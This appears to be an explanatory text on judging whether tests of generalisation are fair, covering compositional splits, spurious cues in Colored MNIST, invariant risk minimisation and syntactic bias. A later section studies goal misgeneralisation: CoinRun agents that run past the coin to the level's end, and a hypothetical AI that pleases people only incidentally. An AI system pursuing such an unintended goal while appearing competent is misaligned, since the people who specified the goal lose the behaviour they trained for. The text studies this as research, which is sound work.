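A model can also succeed by memorisation on inputs that look new. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences can have the same effect, for instance if they differ only in the position of a step that does nothing. Networks trained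 only on final outputs appeared to handle new sequences well when the training set contained equivalent ones. When the researchers kept equivalent sequences together, either all in the training set or all in the test set, accuracy on new sequences dropped to nearly zero. They propose that a test sequence should count as new only if no training sequence computes the same function.

### Later models on the same task

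The low scores from 2019 came from networks that are now old. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of English text, on the hardest split. With the phrase labels, BERT reached 88.5%, nearly as much as the best task-specific network, while a new LSTM network reached 46.3%. Without the labels, BERT reached only 54.5%.

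The comparison doesn't show whether the transformer architecture or the earlier training made the difference, because the LSTM network had neither. The original experiment used artificial words, so nothing learned earlier could apply to them. The BERT version used English words, and the researchers split expressions such as "not every" into separate words so that BERT could use what it had already learned about them. BERT had therefore learned from more relevant data than the training set alone provided, but it still needed the phrase labels.

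Geiger, Wu and colleagues then raised the score to nearly 100% in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), using labels for only one inner node of the tree, the relation between the two verb phrases. They ran BERT on two examples, copied the part of its internal state that was meant to represent this relation from one into the other, and trained BERT to give the answer that the composition tree gives when the same relation is copied. This training also provided correct answers for combinations that the original training set didn't contain, so the score wasn't achieved under the test's original conditions. It does show that a general-purpose network can represent the solution.

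Results on related tasks are mixed. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of network on logical formulas. Transformers did well on familiar patterns but failed to apply negation in new ones unless the researchers built some of the structure into the network. Large language models do better. According to *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall on rules with exceptions mostly handled negation reliably, although GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three patterns without worked examples. This success can't be attributed to a particular training set because nobody outside the companies knows which logical patterns the models had seen.

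### Fair tests that the condition misses

Geiger and colleagues used their condition to show that two earlier tests were unfair. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (Bowman, 2013) trained a network on the relations between short sentences such as "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark". The most demanding setting removed every example that compared a particular pair of quantifiers, such as "most" and "no", and tested the network on that pair. This left the table for the pair empty, so the reference learner would fail. Geiger and colleagues made the same objection to a 2018 test by Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema, which withheld equivalences such as "all dogs bark" and "no dogs don't bark". These were the only examples that showed certain pairs of quantifiers with the relations of equivalence and negation.

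Bowman's results suggest that this verdict is too broad. His network was right in 93.6% of cases on the withheld pair "most" and "no", and in 94.7% on "two" and "all", but it was never right on "some" and "no". Bowman points out that the relation between "most" and "no" follows from others that were in the training data. If most dogs bark, then some dogs bark, and "some dogs bark" is the exact opposite of "no dogs bark", so "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" can't both be true.

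In his analysis, no such chain leads to the full relation between "some" and "no". The remaining data support only the weaker conclusion that the two sentences can't both be true, not that one of them must be. The network gave this weaker answer in 84% of the cases, which is hard to call a mistake in reasoning. But it gave the same wrong answer every time when only the examples with "bark" were missing, even though the training set still contained the same comparison with other words.

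The condition is sufficient for fairness but not necessary, because it treats every row of every table as a separate fact, and a learner that can derive some rows from others needs fewer of them. If we assume that relations can be chained, the test on "most" and "no" is fair, but the test on "some" and "no" is not.

Intermediate labels aren't always necessary either. If T ⇒ ¬T and T ⇒ εT move from the test set to the training set in the logic example, only the first row of the table of middle values still fits, and it determines the answers to the remaining two sentences. Six training sentences with only final answers are therefore enough to determine the rest, as four with intermediate values are, provided the middle node has only two possible values. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a similar example with three binary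 digits, where the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The answers for six of the eight possible inputs determine the other two without intermediate labels.

Li also proves a general theorem, and has checked the proof by computer. Suppose every combination that the test requires at any node has appeared at that node in training. A model that is right on all the training data is then certain to be right on the test if it meets three requirements:

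- It computes its answers in the same steps as a correct tree.
- On the training data, its internal values distinguish everything that the tree's values distinguish.
- It uses no more internal values than the tree does.

The last requirement excludes the extra middle values that brought back the 14 or 16 labelings. Li describes these requirements as necessary too, but the proof of necessity assumes, without independent proof, that the combinations required by the test appeared in training or that something equivalent holds.

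Assuming that the same function operates in several places can also replace missing rows. Geiger and colleagues tried their exchange method on a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a square, where the top left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. In training, the top right digit was never 1, 2 or 3, and the other two positions had their own missing digits. The final step had therefore never received a 1 from the top right, so the condition wasn't met. A standard image network scored 99.1% in training and 0% in the test, and labels for all four digits didn't help.

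The answers are still determined if we assume that a 1 means the same in every position and that the final step just passes on the chosen digit. When the researchers built this assumption into training by exchanging internal states between different positions, the network reached 93.9%. It stayed at 0.1% when they exchanged states only within the same position. The exchanges between positions again included the correct answers for the missing cases, so the improvement shows that the assumption is useful, not that the network can discover it.

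### Tasks without a known tree

Most real tasks have no known composition tree. Nobody has a complete list of the steps that lead from a photograph to the word "cow", or of all the values that could pass between them. Without such a list, nobody can check that the training data covers every combination at every step. Li's theorem requires only that some correct tree exists and gives no method for finding it. For continuous quantities, such as an object's position in a picture, the tables would need infinitely many rows, although *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) formulates a related coverage condition for such data.

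The definition is easiest to apply when a program generates the data, as with Pruthi and colleagues' string operations, because the program's steps provide both the tree and the intermediate values. But generating the data with a program doesn't guarantee a fair split. Researchers later judged one split of ReaSCAN, a navigation benchmark with program-generated examples, to be unfair. Someone still has to compare the combinations in the training set with those the test requires.

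Intermediate values also don't guarantee success in practice. Pruthi and colleagues trained some of their transformers on the result of every step, the same kind of information the reference learner receives. They then varied how much the positions and neighbours of each operation differed between training and test. The larger the difference, the worse the networks did, with or without the intermediate results. A change in frequency wouldn't affect the reference learner, which needs each row only once. A designer who wants to separate missing information from difficulty should therefore report both whether and how often each combination occurs in training.

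A partial tree can still be useful. In the inference task, labels for a single inner node were enough for BERT once the training method used them. A designer might know one intermediate quantity with confidence, such as which object a command refers to, and leave the rest of the process open. To claim that the test is fair, the designer then has to argue or demonstrate that this much structure determines the answers, because the lookup tables alone can no longer establish fairness.

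### A learner with the answers built in

If any learner could serve as the reference learner, every test would be fair, because one could write a program that ignores the training data and prints the correct test answers. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by fixing a particular learner in their definition, but other tasks will need other learners, and their designers will have to choose what to build into them.

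The logic example suggests that we can detect a learner that has been given too much by keeping the same sentences and tree but replacing "if … then" with another rule for combining two truth values, such as "or". There are 16 such rules, because each of the four combinations can give T or F. For any of them, the four training sentences with their intermediate values fill every row of the table, so the lookup learner gets all the test sentences right. A program that has stored the original test answers fails whenever the new rule changes one of them. This shows that the lookup learner's success, unlike the stored program's, comes from the training data.

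This check doesn't show that the tree is a reasonable assumption. The tree is a strong restriction, because a tree with a two-valued middle node can produce only 88 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings of the eight sentences. The four right sides can be divided into two non-empty groups in seven ways, and for each division the top node can produce 12 labelings that depend on the group. That makes 84 labelings, and another four ignore the right side. The assumption excludes the remaining 168 labelings before the learner sees any data, so it needs a justification other than making the test solvable.

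The inference experiment had such grounds. Its tree came from natural logic, a theory of how the meanings of words and phrases determine which sentences follow from which. Linguists and logicians had developed this theory before the test existed. Geiger and colleagues also obtained the correct answers independently of the tree, by translating each pair of sentences into formal logic and using an automatic theorem prover to check whether one followed from the other. The reference learner's perfect score therefore meant that its answers matched the theorem prover's.

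They first had to extend the theory, because the existing version would have treated "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" as unrelated, although the two sentences contradict each other. Adapting a reference learner in this way is legitimate when a separate source confirms the answers, as the theorem prover did here. If the only evidence for a change is that the learner now gives the answers the designer wanted, its perfect score no longer supports the claim that the test is fair.

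## When the training data fit two rules equally well

ReaSCAN, the navigation benchmark with the unfair split, tests whether a system can follow commands such as "walk to the small red square" in a six-by-six grid. Its developers built seven test sets from kinds of command they had withheld from training. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) trained a transformer that scored between 76.3% and 99.6% on six of the sets but only 27.3% on the seventh, C2. No earlier model in their comparison had scored above 25.7% on C2.

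Sikarwar and his co-authors found that the training commands fit two rules, and that the models had learned the one that gives wrong answers on C2, which was meant to test nested descriptions. This gave another explanation for the low scores, which had looked like evidence that neural networks can't handle such descriptions.

### A rival reading of "that is"

The longest training commands have the form "pull the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder and in the same column as a green circle". Both conditions apply to the red square. The C2 commands replace "and" with a second "that is", so the last condition now applies to the blue cylinder.

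English speakers see the difference at once, but these models learned from the training commands alone. To show what information such a learner has, Sikarwar and colleagues replaced "that is" with the nonsense word "tafyo" and "and" with "axyo". In training, "tafyo" always follows the first object, "axyo" comes later, and both add a condition on the first object. Two rules for "tafyo" fit these commands equally well. It could add a condition on the object just before it, or on the first object in the command. Under the formal definition, the reference learner's tables have no row for a condition on the second object.

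Suppose a grid contains these objects:

| Object | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Red square A | 1 | 5 |
| Red square B | 4 | 2 |
| Blue cylinder | 1 | 2 |
| Another blue cylinder | 4 | 6 |
| Green circle | 5 | 2 |

The target of the C2 command is square A under the intended reading, because it shares a row with the cylinder in the green circle's column. Under the rival reading, the target is square B, because it shares a row with a cylinder and is itself in the green circle's column.

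To check which reading their model followed, the researchers changed the second "that is" in every C2 command to "and". The model's prediction stayed the same for 93% of the commands. It also handled 99% of the changed commands correctly, so it wasn't guessing but had learned the rival rule and applied it well.

At most 7% of the predictions changed with the wording, and about 1% of the predictions for the "and" version were wrong. So both readings must lead to the same actions in at least 19% of the C2 commands (27.3 − 7 − 1). Most of the model's 27.3% score on C2 therefore came from commands that don't distinguish between the two rules.

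For a fairer test, the researchers added the 6,000 C2 commands to 100,000 of the original training examples. The model then scored 85.6% on 4,500 new commands with one more level of nesting. These commands differ from those in the original test, and the new test still assumes that a third "that is" works like the second. But the result shows that a transformer can learn nested descriptions once the training data contain some.

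Other designers can use the same procedure:

1. Look for a rival rule that fits every training example but gives different answers in the test. Nonsense words help, because they take away knowledge that the designer has and the learner doesn't.
2. Check whether the model's wrong answers consistently follow the rival rule.
3. Add training examples on which the two rules disagree.
4. Test the model again on questions that are not among the additions.

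The first step is enough to show that a test is unfair. The second explains the model's mistakes, but a model could also fail an unfair test at random. If the model still fails in the last step, missing information can no longer explain the failure.

Finding the rival rule can be hard. The transformer's second-lowest score, 76.3%, was on a set called C1, whose commands have three conditions instead of two. Sikarwar and his co-authors suspected a similar flaw there but could not identify it.

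### Colour and shape in Colored MNIST

The two readings of "that is" fit the training data equally well. A spurious cue can fit the training data even better than the cue the designer intended. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a test of this kind in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels and coloured each image red or green. Red usually went with label 1 in training and with label 0 in the test.

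They made two training sets, or environments, in which colour matched the label at different rates. If both labels are equally common, the last row of the table follows from the first two by Bayes' rule.

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Both pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape matches the label | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
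| Label follows shape when the two cues disagree | 43% | 25% | 35% | 96% |

In the pooled data, the label matches shape but not colour in 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% of images, and colour but not shape in 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25%. When shape and colour disagree, shape is therefore right about 35% of the time (11.25 / 32.5). A learner that treats the training data as one pool does best to always follow colour, which makes it right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

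An ordinary network trained on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% on the pooled data, so the network must have memorised some individual images. The network is hard to fault for its low test score, because nothing in the pooled data indicates that the answer for the same input will change, which is called concept shift. A red 3 has the label 1 in 65% of cases in the pooled data, but the label 0 in 96% of cases in the test.

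The random label flips are essential to the design because, without them, shape would predict the label perfectly and minimising training errors would favour shape.

Now suppose the learner also knows which environment each image came from. Colour's reliability changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while shape's stays at 75%. If we assume that the right cue has the same relation to the label in every environment, we can rule out colour but not shape. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, builds in this assumption. It looks for a representation of the images for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

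| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The first two networks trained on the same images. Their results differed because of the record of where each image came from and an assumption about what that record means. Environment labels are therefore part of the training experience, and a designer who shuffles the data can make a fair test unfair. The makers of MNIST shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets had similar mixes. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this discards the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

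The assumption is not enough on its own, because a classifier that ignores the image is also equally good in every environment. The learner also has to choose the most accurate of the invariant classifiers. Even then, a particular method may fail to find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can fail on very simple problems modelled on the examples used to motivate IRM, and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training. A failure by IRM therefore does not prove that a test is unfair.

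### When a problem is unlearnable

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define when stability in training is a reliable guide to stability elsewhere. They use "domain" for what IRM's authors call an environment, and they measure two properties of each feature φ:

- Its variation V is the largest difference, between any two domains, in how the feature is distributed among examples with the same label.
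- Its informativeness is how well the feature separates the labels, taking for each pair of labels the domain where it separates them worst.

A problem is OOD-learnable if there are a threshold δ and a function s such that every feature with an informativeness of at least δ in the training domains satisfies

V(φ, all domains) ≤ s(V(φ, training domains)).

The function s must be increasing and at least as large as its argument, and it must equal zero at zero and approach zero as its argument does. This means an informative feature that hardly varies in training may vary somewhat more elsewhere, but a feature that doesn't vary at all in training must not vary anywhere.

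Their example of an unlearnable problem is a stricter version of Colored MNIST. In every training domain, all images with label 0 have a red background and all with label 1 have a blue one. In the other domains the colours are swapped. Suppose we measure differences by total variation distance, which for a two-valued feature is the difference between two probabilities. The variation of colour is then 0 in training and 1, the maximum, over all domains. So s(0) would have to be at least 1, but it must be 0. Raising δ doesn't help, because colour separates the labels perfectly in training, and a threshold that excluded it would exclude every feature and make the condition empty.

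Ye and colleagues add that the training data alone leave it unclear whether the task is to tell the digits apart or the colours.

The original Colored MNIST problem, by contrast, is learnable if shape and colour are the only candidate features. The variation of shape is 0 both in training and overall. The variation of colour is 0.1 in training (90% against 80%) and 0.8 overall (90% against 10%), an increase that the function s(x) = 8x exactly allows. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, its variation in training would have been 0 and the problem would have been unlearnable.

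Ye and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra error in new domains, which shrinks to zero as the variation of the learned features in training does. The limit depends on s, and nobody can calculate s from the training domains alone, because it describes how they relate to the unseen ones. A developer who deploys a system in the world can only assume that a suitable s exists. A benchmark designer has both sets of domains and can check. (Whether a benchmark's test domains really make the spurious cue misleading is another thing to check.)

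### How many environments are enough

Two environments exposed one spurious cue in Colored MNIST. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in general. In their model, each input is a mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each of E training environments, so a shortage of examples can't cause a failure.

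If the features mix linearly and d of them are environmental, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) finds the best invariant classifier when there are more than d training environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d environments or fewer, as long as they differ enough, a classifier that uses environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and make fewer training errors than the correct one. IRM then selects the wrong classifier even if it optimises its objective perfectly.

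A small example shows why. Suppose there are two environmental features, and the table gives the strength of each one's association with the label. (The random spread of the features is the same everywhere.)

| Environment | Strength of feature 1 | Strength of feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Across environments A and B, each feature is unstable but their sum is perfectly stable. For a learner that has seen only A and B, the sum therefore passes the invariance check, even though neither feature is reliable. The sum fails the check once environment C is added. No other weighted sum passes in all three environments either, because the weights p and q would have to satisfy p + 3q = 3p + q = p + q, which is possible only if both are zero. Each new environment adds one equation, and ruling out every combination takes more equations than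 features.

By this count, Colored MNIST has enough environments, with two for its one environmental feature, colour, although its images don't fit the linear model. Photographs are a much harder case because background, lighting, season and camera can all vary with location, and nobody has a complete list of such features. Under this model, a designer who collects photographs from three countries and calls the test fair on the grounds of invariance is assuming that at most two environmental features matter.

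If the features mix nonlinearly, there is no such threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and switches to the environmental ones elsewhere. With many environmental features, it differs from the correct classifier on only an exponentially small fraction of the training data. It comes close to satisfying IRM's condition, yet its accuracy falls almost to zero in a distant environment where the environmental features' association with the label is reversed. The classifier resembles Kripke's "quus", which also matches the ordinary rule in every case anyone has checked. Data alone can exclude such a classifier only if the training environments nearly cover all the possible ones, and in that case ordinary training would do about as well as IRM.

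Extra assumptions can replace extra environments. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) note that some later methods need fewer environments because they impose stricter conditions on what must stay constant. Their own method also assumes that the invariant and environmental features are independent among examples with the same label and environment, which may or may not be reasonable depending on the data.

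### Ambiguous tests that reveal inductive bias

Some researchers leave the training data ambiguous on purpose, because a learner's choice between two rules that fit equally well reveals its inductive bias.

The best-known example comes from linguistics. To turn "The child can sleep" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary verb to the front: "Can the child sleep?" Two rules fit this example. One moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They give different results for "The child who has eaten can sleep". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Can the child who has eaten sleep?", whereas moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the child who eaten can sleep?"

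According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026), sentences that could teach children the difference make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to them. Yet children from about four years and seven months consistently follow the main-clause rule. Noam Chomsky and others concluded that children must start with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

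McCoy, Frank and Linzen gave neural networks a similar problem in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) and *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). They generated sentences from a small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. Every question in the training set fitted both rules. The networks then had to form questions from sentences with a relative clause on the subject, for which the two rules produce different questions. In the 2018 study, one of six recurrent architectures consistently learned the main-clause rule.

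Transformers showed the opposite bias. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) scored only the first word of each question, which is enough to identify the rule because the two auxiliaries always differ. The median accuracy was 0.03%, with almost no variation between training runs. A network with no bias would have scored around 50%. A score near zero means that the transformers applied the first-auxiliary rule almost every time, so it shows a bias as clearly as a score near 100% would.

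The training data gave the transformers no evidence favouring the main-clause rule over the other rule, so the result doesn't show that they can't learn it. Testing that ability would require a training set that includes some questions on which the two rules give different answers. It makes sense to report a test like this as the share of answers that follow each rule, with a separate count for answers that follow neither. If one share is called "accuracy", readers may mistake a preference for one rule for an inability to learn the other.

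Comparing networks with children is also difficult because children hear far more than pairs of statements and questions. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) addressed this by training networks on transcripts of speech to children. Some networks learned only to form questions, while others first learned to predict the next word in the transcripts, which could have taught them about sentence structure in general. The 2026 review lists the study among those in which neural networks failed to learn the main-clause rule without a built-in structural bias.

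*How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) also applies the same design to passive sentences. From "The dog chased the cat", a network might learn to move either the object or the second noun to the front. These rules give different results for "The dog by the tree chased the cat", where the object is "the cat" but the second noun is "tree".

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game where the agent starts on the far left of each level, has to get past obstacles, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin on the far right.

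In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned exactly the same rewards in training.

The success rate alone does not show this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it died or got stuck less often. Langosco and colleagues also used a baseline, an agent that cannot see the coin. Their trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than expected from this baseline, so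 they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

"Get to the end" is ambiguous, because every training level ended in a wall with the coin next to it. The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall. To find out, the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases, it went through the wall and kept moving right. The agent's network also has a part that estimates future rewards, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's movements and its reward estimates therefore followed different rules, and neither was the intended one.

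Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, treat cases like this as failures because the system received correct feedback throughout training and still pursued an unintended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to CoinRun. The agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the designers specified the goal correctly, but the agent learned a different one.

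The opposing view is that the word "misgeneralization" presupposes a correct way to generalise, which the training levels don't supply. Langosco and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the link between situations and rewards is underspecified in their game, so the failure is unavoidable if the learner's inductive bias doesn't match the designers' intention. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both make the same policies optimal for every training distribution. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

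*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the term on other grounds. It imagines an AI that makes people happy in training only because a mixture of other goals happens to make it act that way. Such an AI never had the goal of making people happy, so that goal could not have generalised wrongly. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals through behaviour. On their definition, the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end if its actions are consistent with that goal, whatever goes on inside it.

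"Error" is too strong a word for how well the agent learned. The training data fit both rules, and a learner with the opposite bias would have had no better evidence for going to the coin. The agent still competently does something its designers don't want. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than a breakdown, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck. An unfair test can therefore reveal a real risk, but it can't show that the agent overlooked something in its training.

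In another of their experiments, it is not clear which answer should count as correct. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Based on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that such agents detect the target through one particular colour channel of the image, rather than having a general preference for colour over shape. The choice of channel is arbitrary, and retraining with only the random starting point changed can reverse the preference. A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about the bias of its architecture. The transformers' preference for the first auxiliary is better established, because it hardly varied between runs.

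### Breaking the tie in training

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the moved coin much more often in the test, and adding more such levels improved the result further. Since the learning method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the data caused the original failure. The intervention was also surprisingly small. If an agent that always runs to the end misses a moved coin about 41% of the time, as in the replication, it loses only 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of the available rewards in training.

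A few training examples that distinguish the two rules are not always enough to make a system learn the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They first always put the cheese in the top right corner, then anywhere within a region around that corner. Even a small region distinguishes the two rules, because going to the corner no longer always leads to the cheese. But the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

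Shah and colleagues report a similar result for a game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. Shields protect it from the monsters but earn no reward. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and then played for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained in episodes of 200 steps. Missing information can't fully explain this, because apples earned rewards in training and shields never did, which was enough to tell the two goals apart. But the agent had little to lose during training by collecting shields all the time. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

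*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare examples may have so little effect. Standard training maximises average reward, so a policy that pursues the wrong goal is nearly optimal if the situations that expose it are rare. The paper proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best reward the agent could have got in a situation and the reward it got. A rare level in which the agent runs past the coin then matters as much as a common one.

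## New combinations of familiar parts, and words seen only once

In the weapons game, three records determined the weapon for a new combination of class and role only because class and role acted independently. Every test on new combinations needs an assumption about how the parts combine, and a short calculation shows how much depends on that assumption.

Suppose a learner has three training examples of a function with two inputs: f(0, 0) = 1, f(3, 0) = 4 and f(0, 2) = 6. The test question is f(3, 2). If the output is the sum of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, so that f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), then changing x from 0 to 3 adds the same amount whatever y is. Therefore

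f(3, 2) = f(3, 0) + f(0, 2) − f(0, 0) = 4 + 6 − 1 = 9.

Now suppose the true function also contains a product: f(x, y) = 1 + x + 2.5y + xy. In each training example x or y is zero, so the xy term is zero and the three training values stay the same, but f(3, 2) is now 15. Adding more examples of this kind would never reveal the xy term.

Suppose the learner may assume that the output is a term that depends on x plus a term that depends on y. With ten possible values of x and ten of y, 19 suitable examples then determine all 100 outputs. But it isn't enough for every value to appear in some example. If the only examples are f(0, 0) = 1 and f(3, 2) = 9, the learner has seen both of these x values and both of these y values, yet f(3, 0) and f(0, 2) could be any two numbers that add up to 10.

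### Compositional and sufficient support

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* extends this reasoning from sums to other ways of combining parts. The input is a list of components z₁, …, z_K, and the true function has the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each component function φ_k turns one component into an intermediate result, and the composition function C combines these results. In the paper's main example, the two components each describe a small coloured shape, called a sprite. Each component function draws one sprite on its own canvas, and the composition function lays one canvas over the other.

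The theorem places two conditions on the training distribution P, relative to the test distribution Q:

- **Compositional support.** Training and test contain the same values of each component, though not necessarily in the same combinations. In symbols, supp P_k = supp Q_k for every k, where P_k and Q_k are the distributions of component k alone.
- **Sufficient support.** For each value of each component, the training examples with that value together reveal its whole intermediate result.

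The second condition matters because one sprite can hide another. If the sprite in front always covers the left half of the one behind, no training picture shows what that half looks like. Formally, for each value of component k, the training data must contain a finite set of points with that value for which the sum of the derivatives ∂C/∂φ_k has rank M, the number of dimensions of the intermediate result. For sprites, this means that every pixel of the hidden canvas affects at least one training picture. The training examples must also cover a region rather than isolated points, which rules out the pair f(0, 0) and f(3, 2).

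A model that matches f perfectly on P also matches it perfectly on Q if both conditions hold, the functions are smooth enough, the model uses the same composition function as the true process, and the model's intermediate results are correct at one training point. In the sum, this last requirement fixes the constant that could otherwise move from g to h.

The theorem therefore assumes that the learner knows how the parts combine. The learner could reach the answer 9 only because it knew to add the parts. The researchers consider this assumption roughly realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language, where a learner has to discover how words combine.

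To test the theorem, they trained two kinds of network to draw pictures from descriptions of two sprites. The monolithic network received both descriptions at once. The compositional network drew each sprite separately and had the overlay rule built in. In the "orthogonal" training set, one sprite stayed in a base configuration while the other varied, like the examples with a zero in the sum. The front sprite had two base configurations, so it didn't always hide the same part of the back one. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for pictures no more accurate than the average picture would be.

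| Training set | Network | R² on combinations like those in training | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random combinations | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Orthogonal | Monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Orthogonal | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |

With orthogonal training, the monolithic network did worse than it would have by drawing the average picture every time. It had seen the same pictures as the compositional network, but those pictures determine the remaining combinations only for a learner that assumes the overlay rule. Its score is therefore evidence that its inductive bias doesn't lead it to draw the sprites independently, not that it overlooked information in the pictures.

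Breaking the conditions made the compositional network perform worse too. When the training set left out a range of positions, the network's R² fell to 0.895, and the errors lay exactly in that range. When the two sprites were always so similar in position that parts of the back one never showed, R² fell to 0.589. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. With transparent sprites, R² reached 0.979, although no training set can then meet the second condition. A designer can therefore use the conditions to show that a test is fair, but not that it is unfair.

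Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models*, studied the same problem in networks that generate realistic images. In one experiment, they trained models on portraits with four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then had the models generate the other four. DiT, which predicts continuous values, produced convincing new combinations. MaskGIT, which assembles an image from a fixed list of discrete codes, often produced distorted ones. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time, using pictures of simple shapes. Replacing discrete predictions with continuous ones gave the largest improvement. The training combinations were the same throughout, so this difference comes from the models.

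Another experiment removed each label from a training example with a probability of 10%. DiT then failed on several new combinations, even though the test requests included every label. When a label is missing, the network has to infer from the images alone what else varies. A test designer who sees only the final score could mistake the effect of the missing labels for a weakness of the architecture.

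### Measuring how new the combinations are

The sprite experiment held out combinations by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how well any split isolates new combinations. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". Every atom is equally common in both sets, but each verb is paired with a different film.

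A good split, on their account, keeps the distribution of atoms as similar as possible and makes the distribution of compounds as different as possible. Otherwise a low score might come from unfamiliar words rather than unfamiliar combinations. They measure the similarity of two distributions with the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in training and test. The divergence is 1 − C_α, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value gives more weight to whether a compound occurs in training at all than to how often it does, as an example with only two compounds shows.

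| Shares of the two compounds in training | Shares in the test | Divergence with α = 0.5 | Divergence with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 90% and 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% | 0.29 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the training set contains both compounds but in very different proportions. In the second, half of the test set consists of a compound that never appears in training. The second split ranks as more demanding only when α = 0.1.

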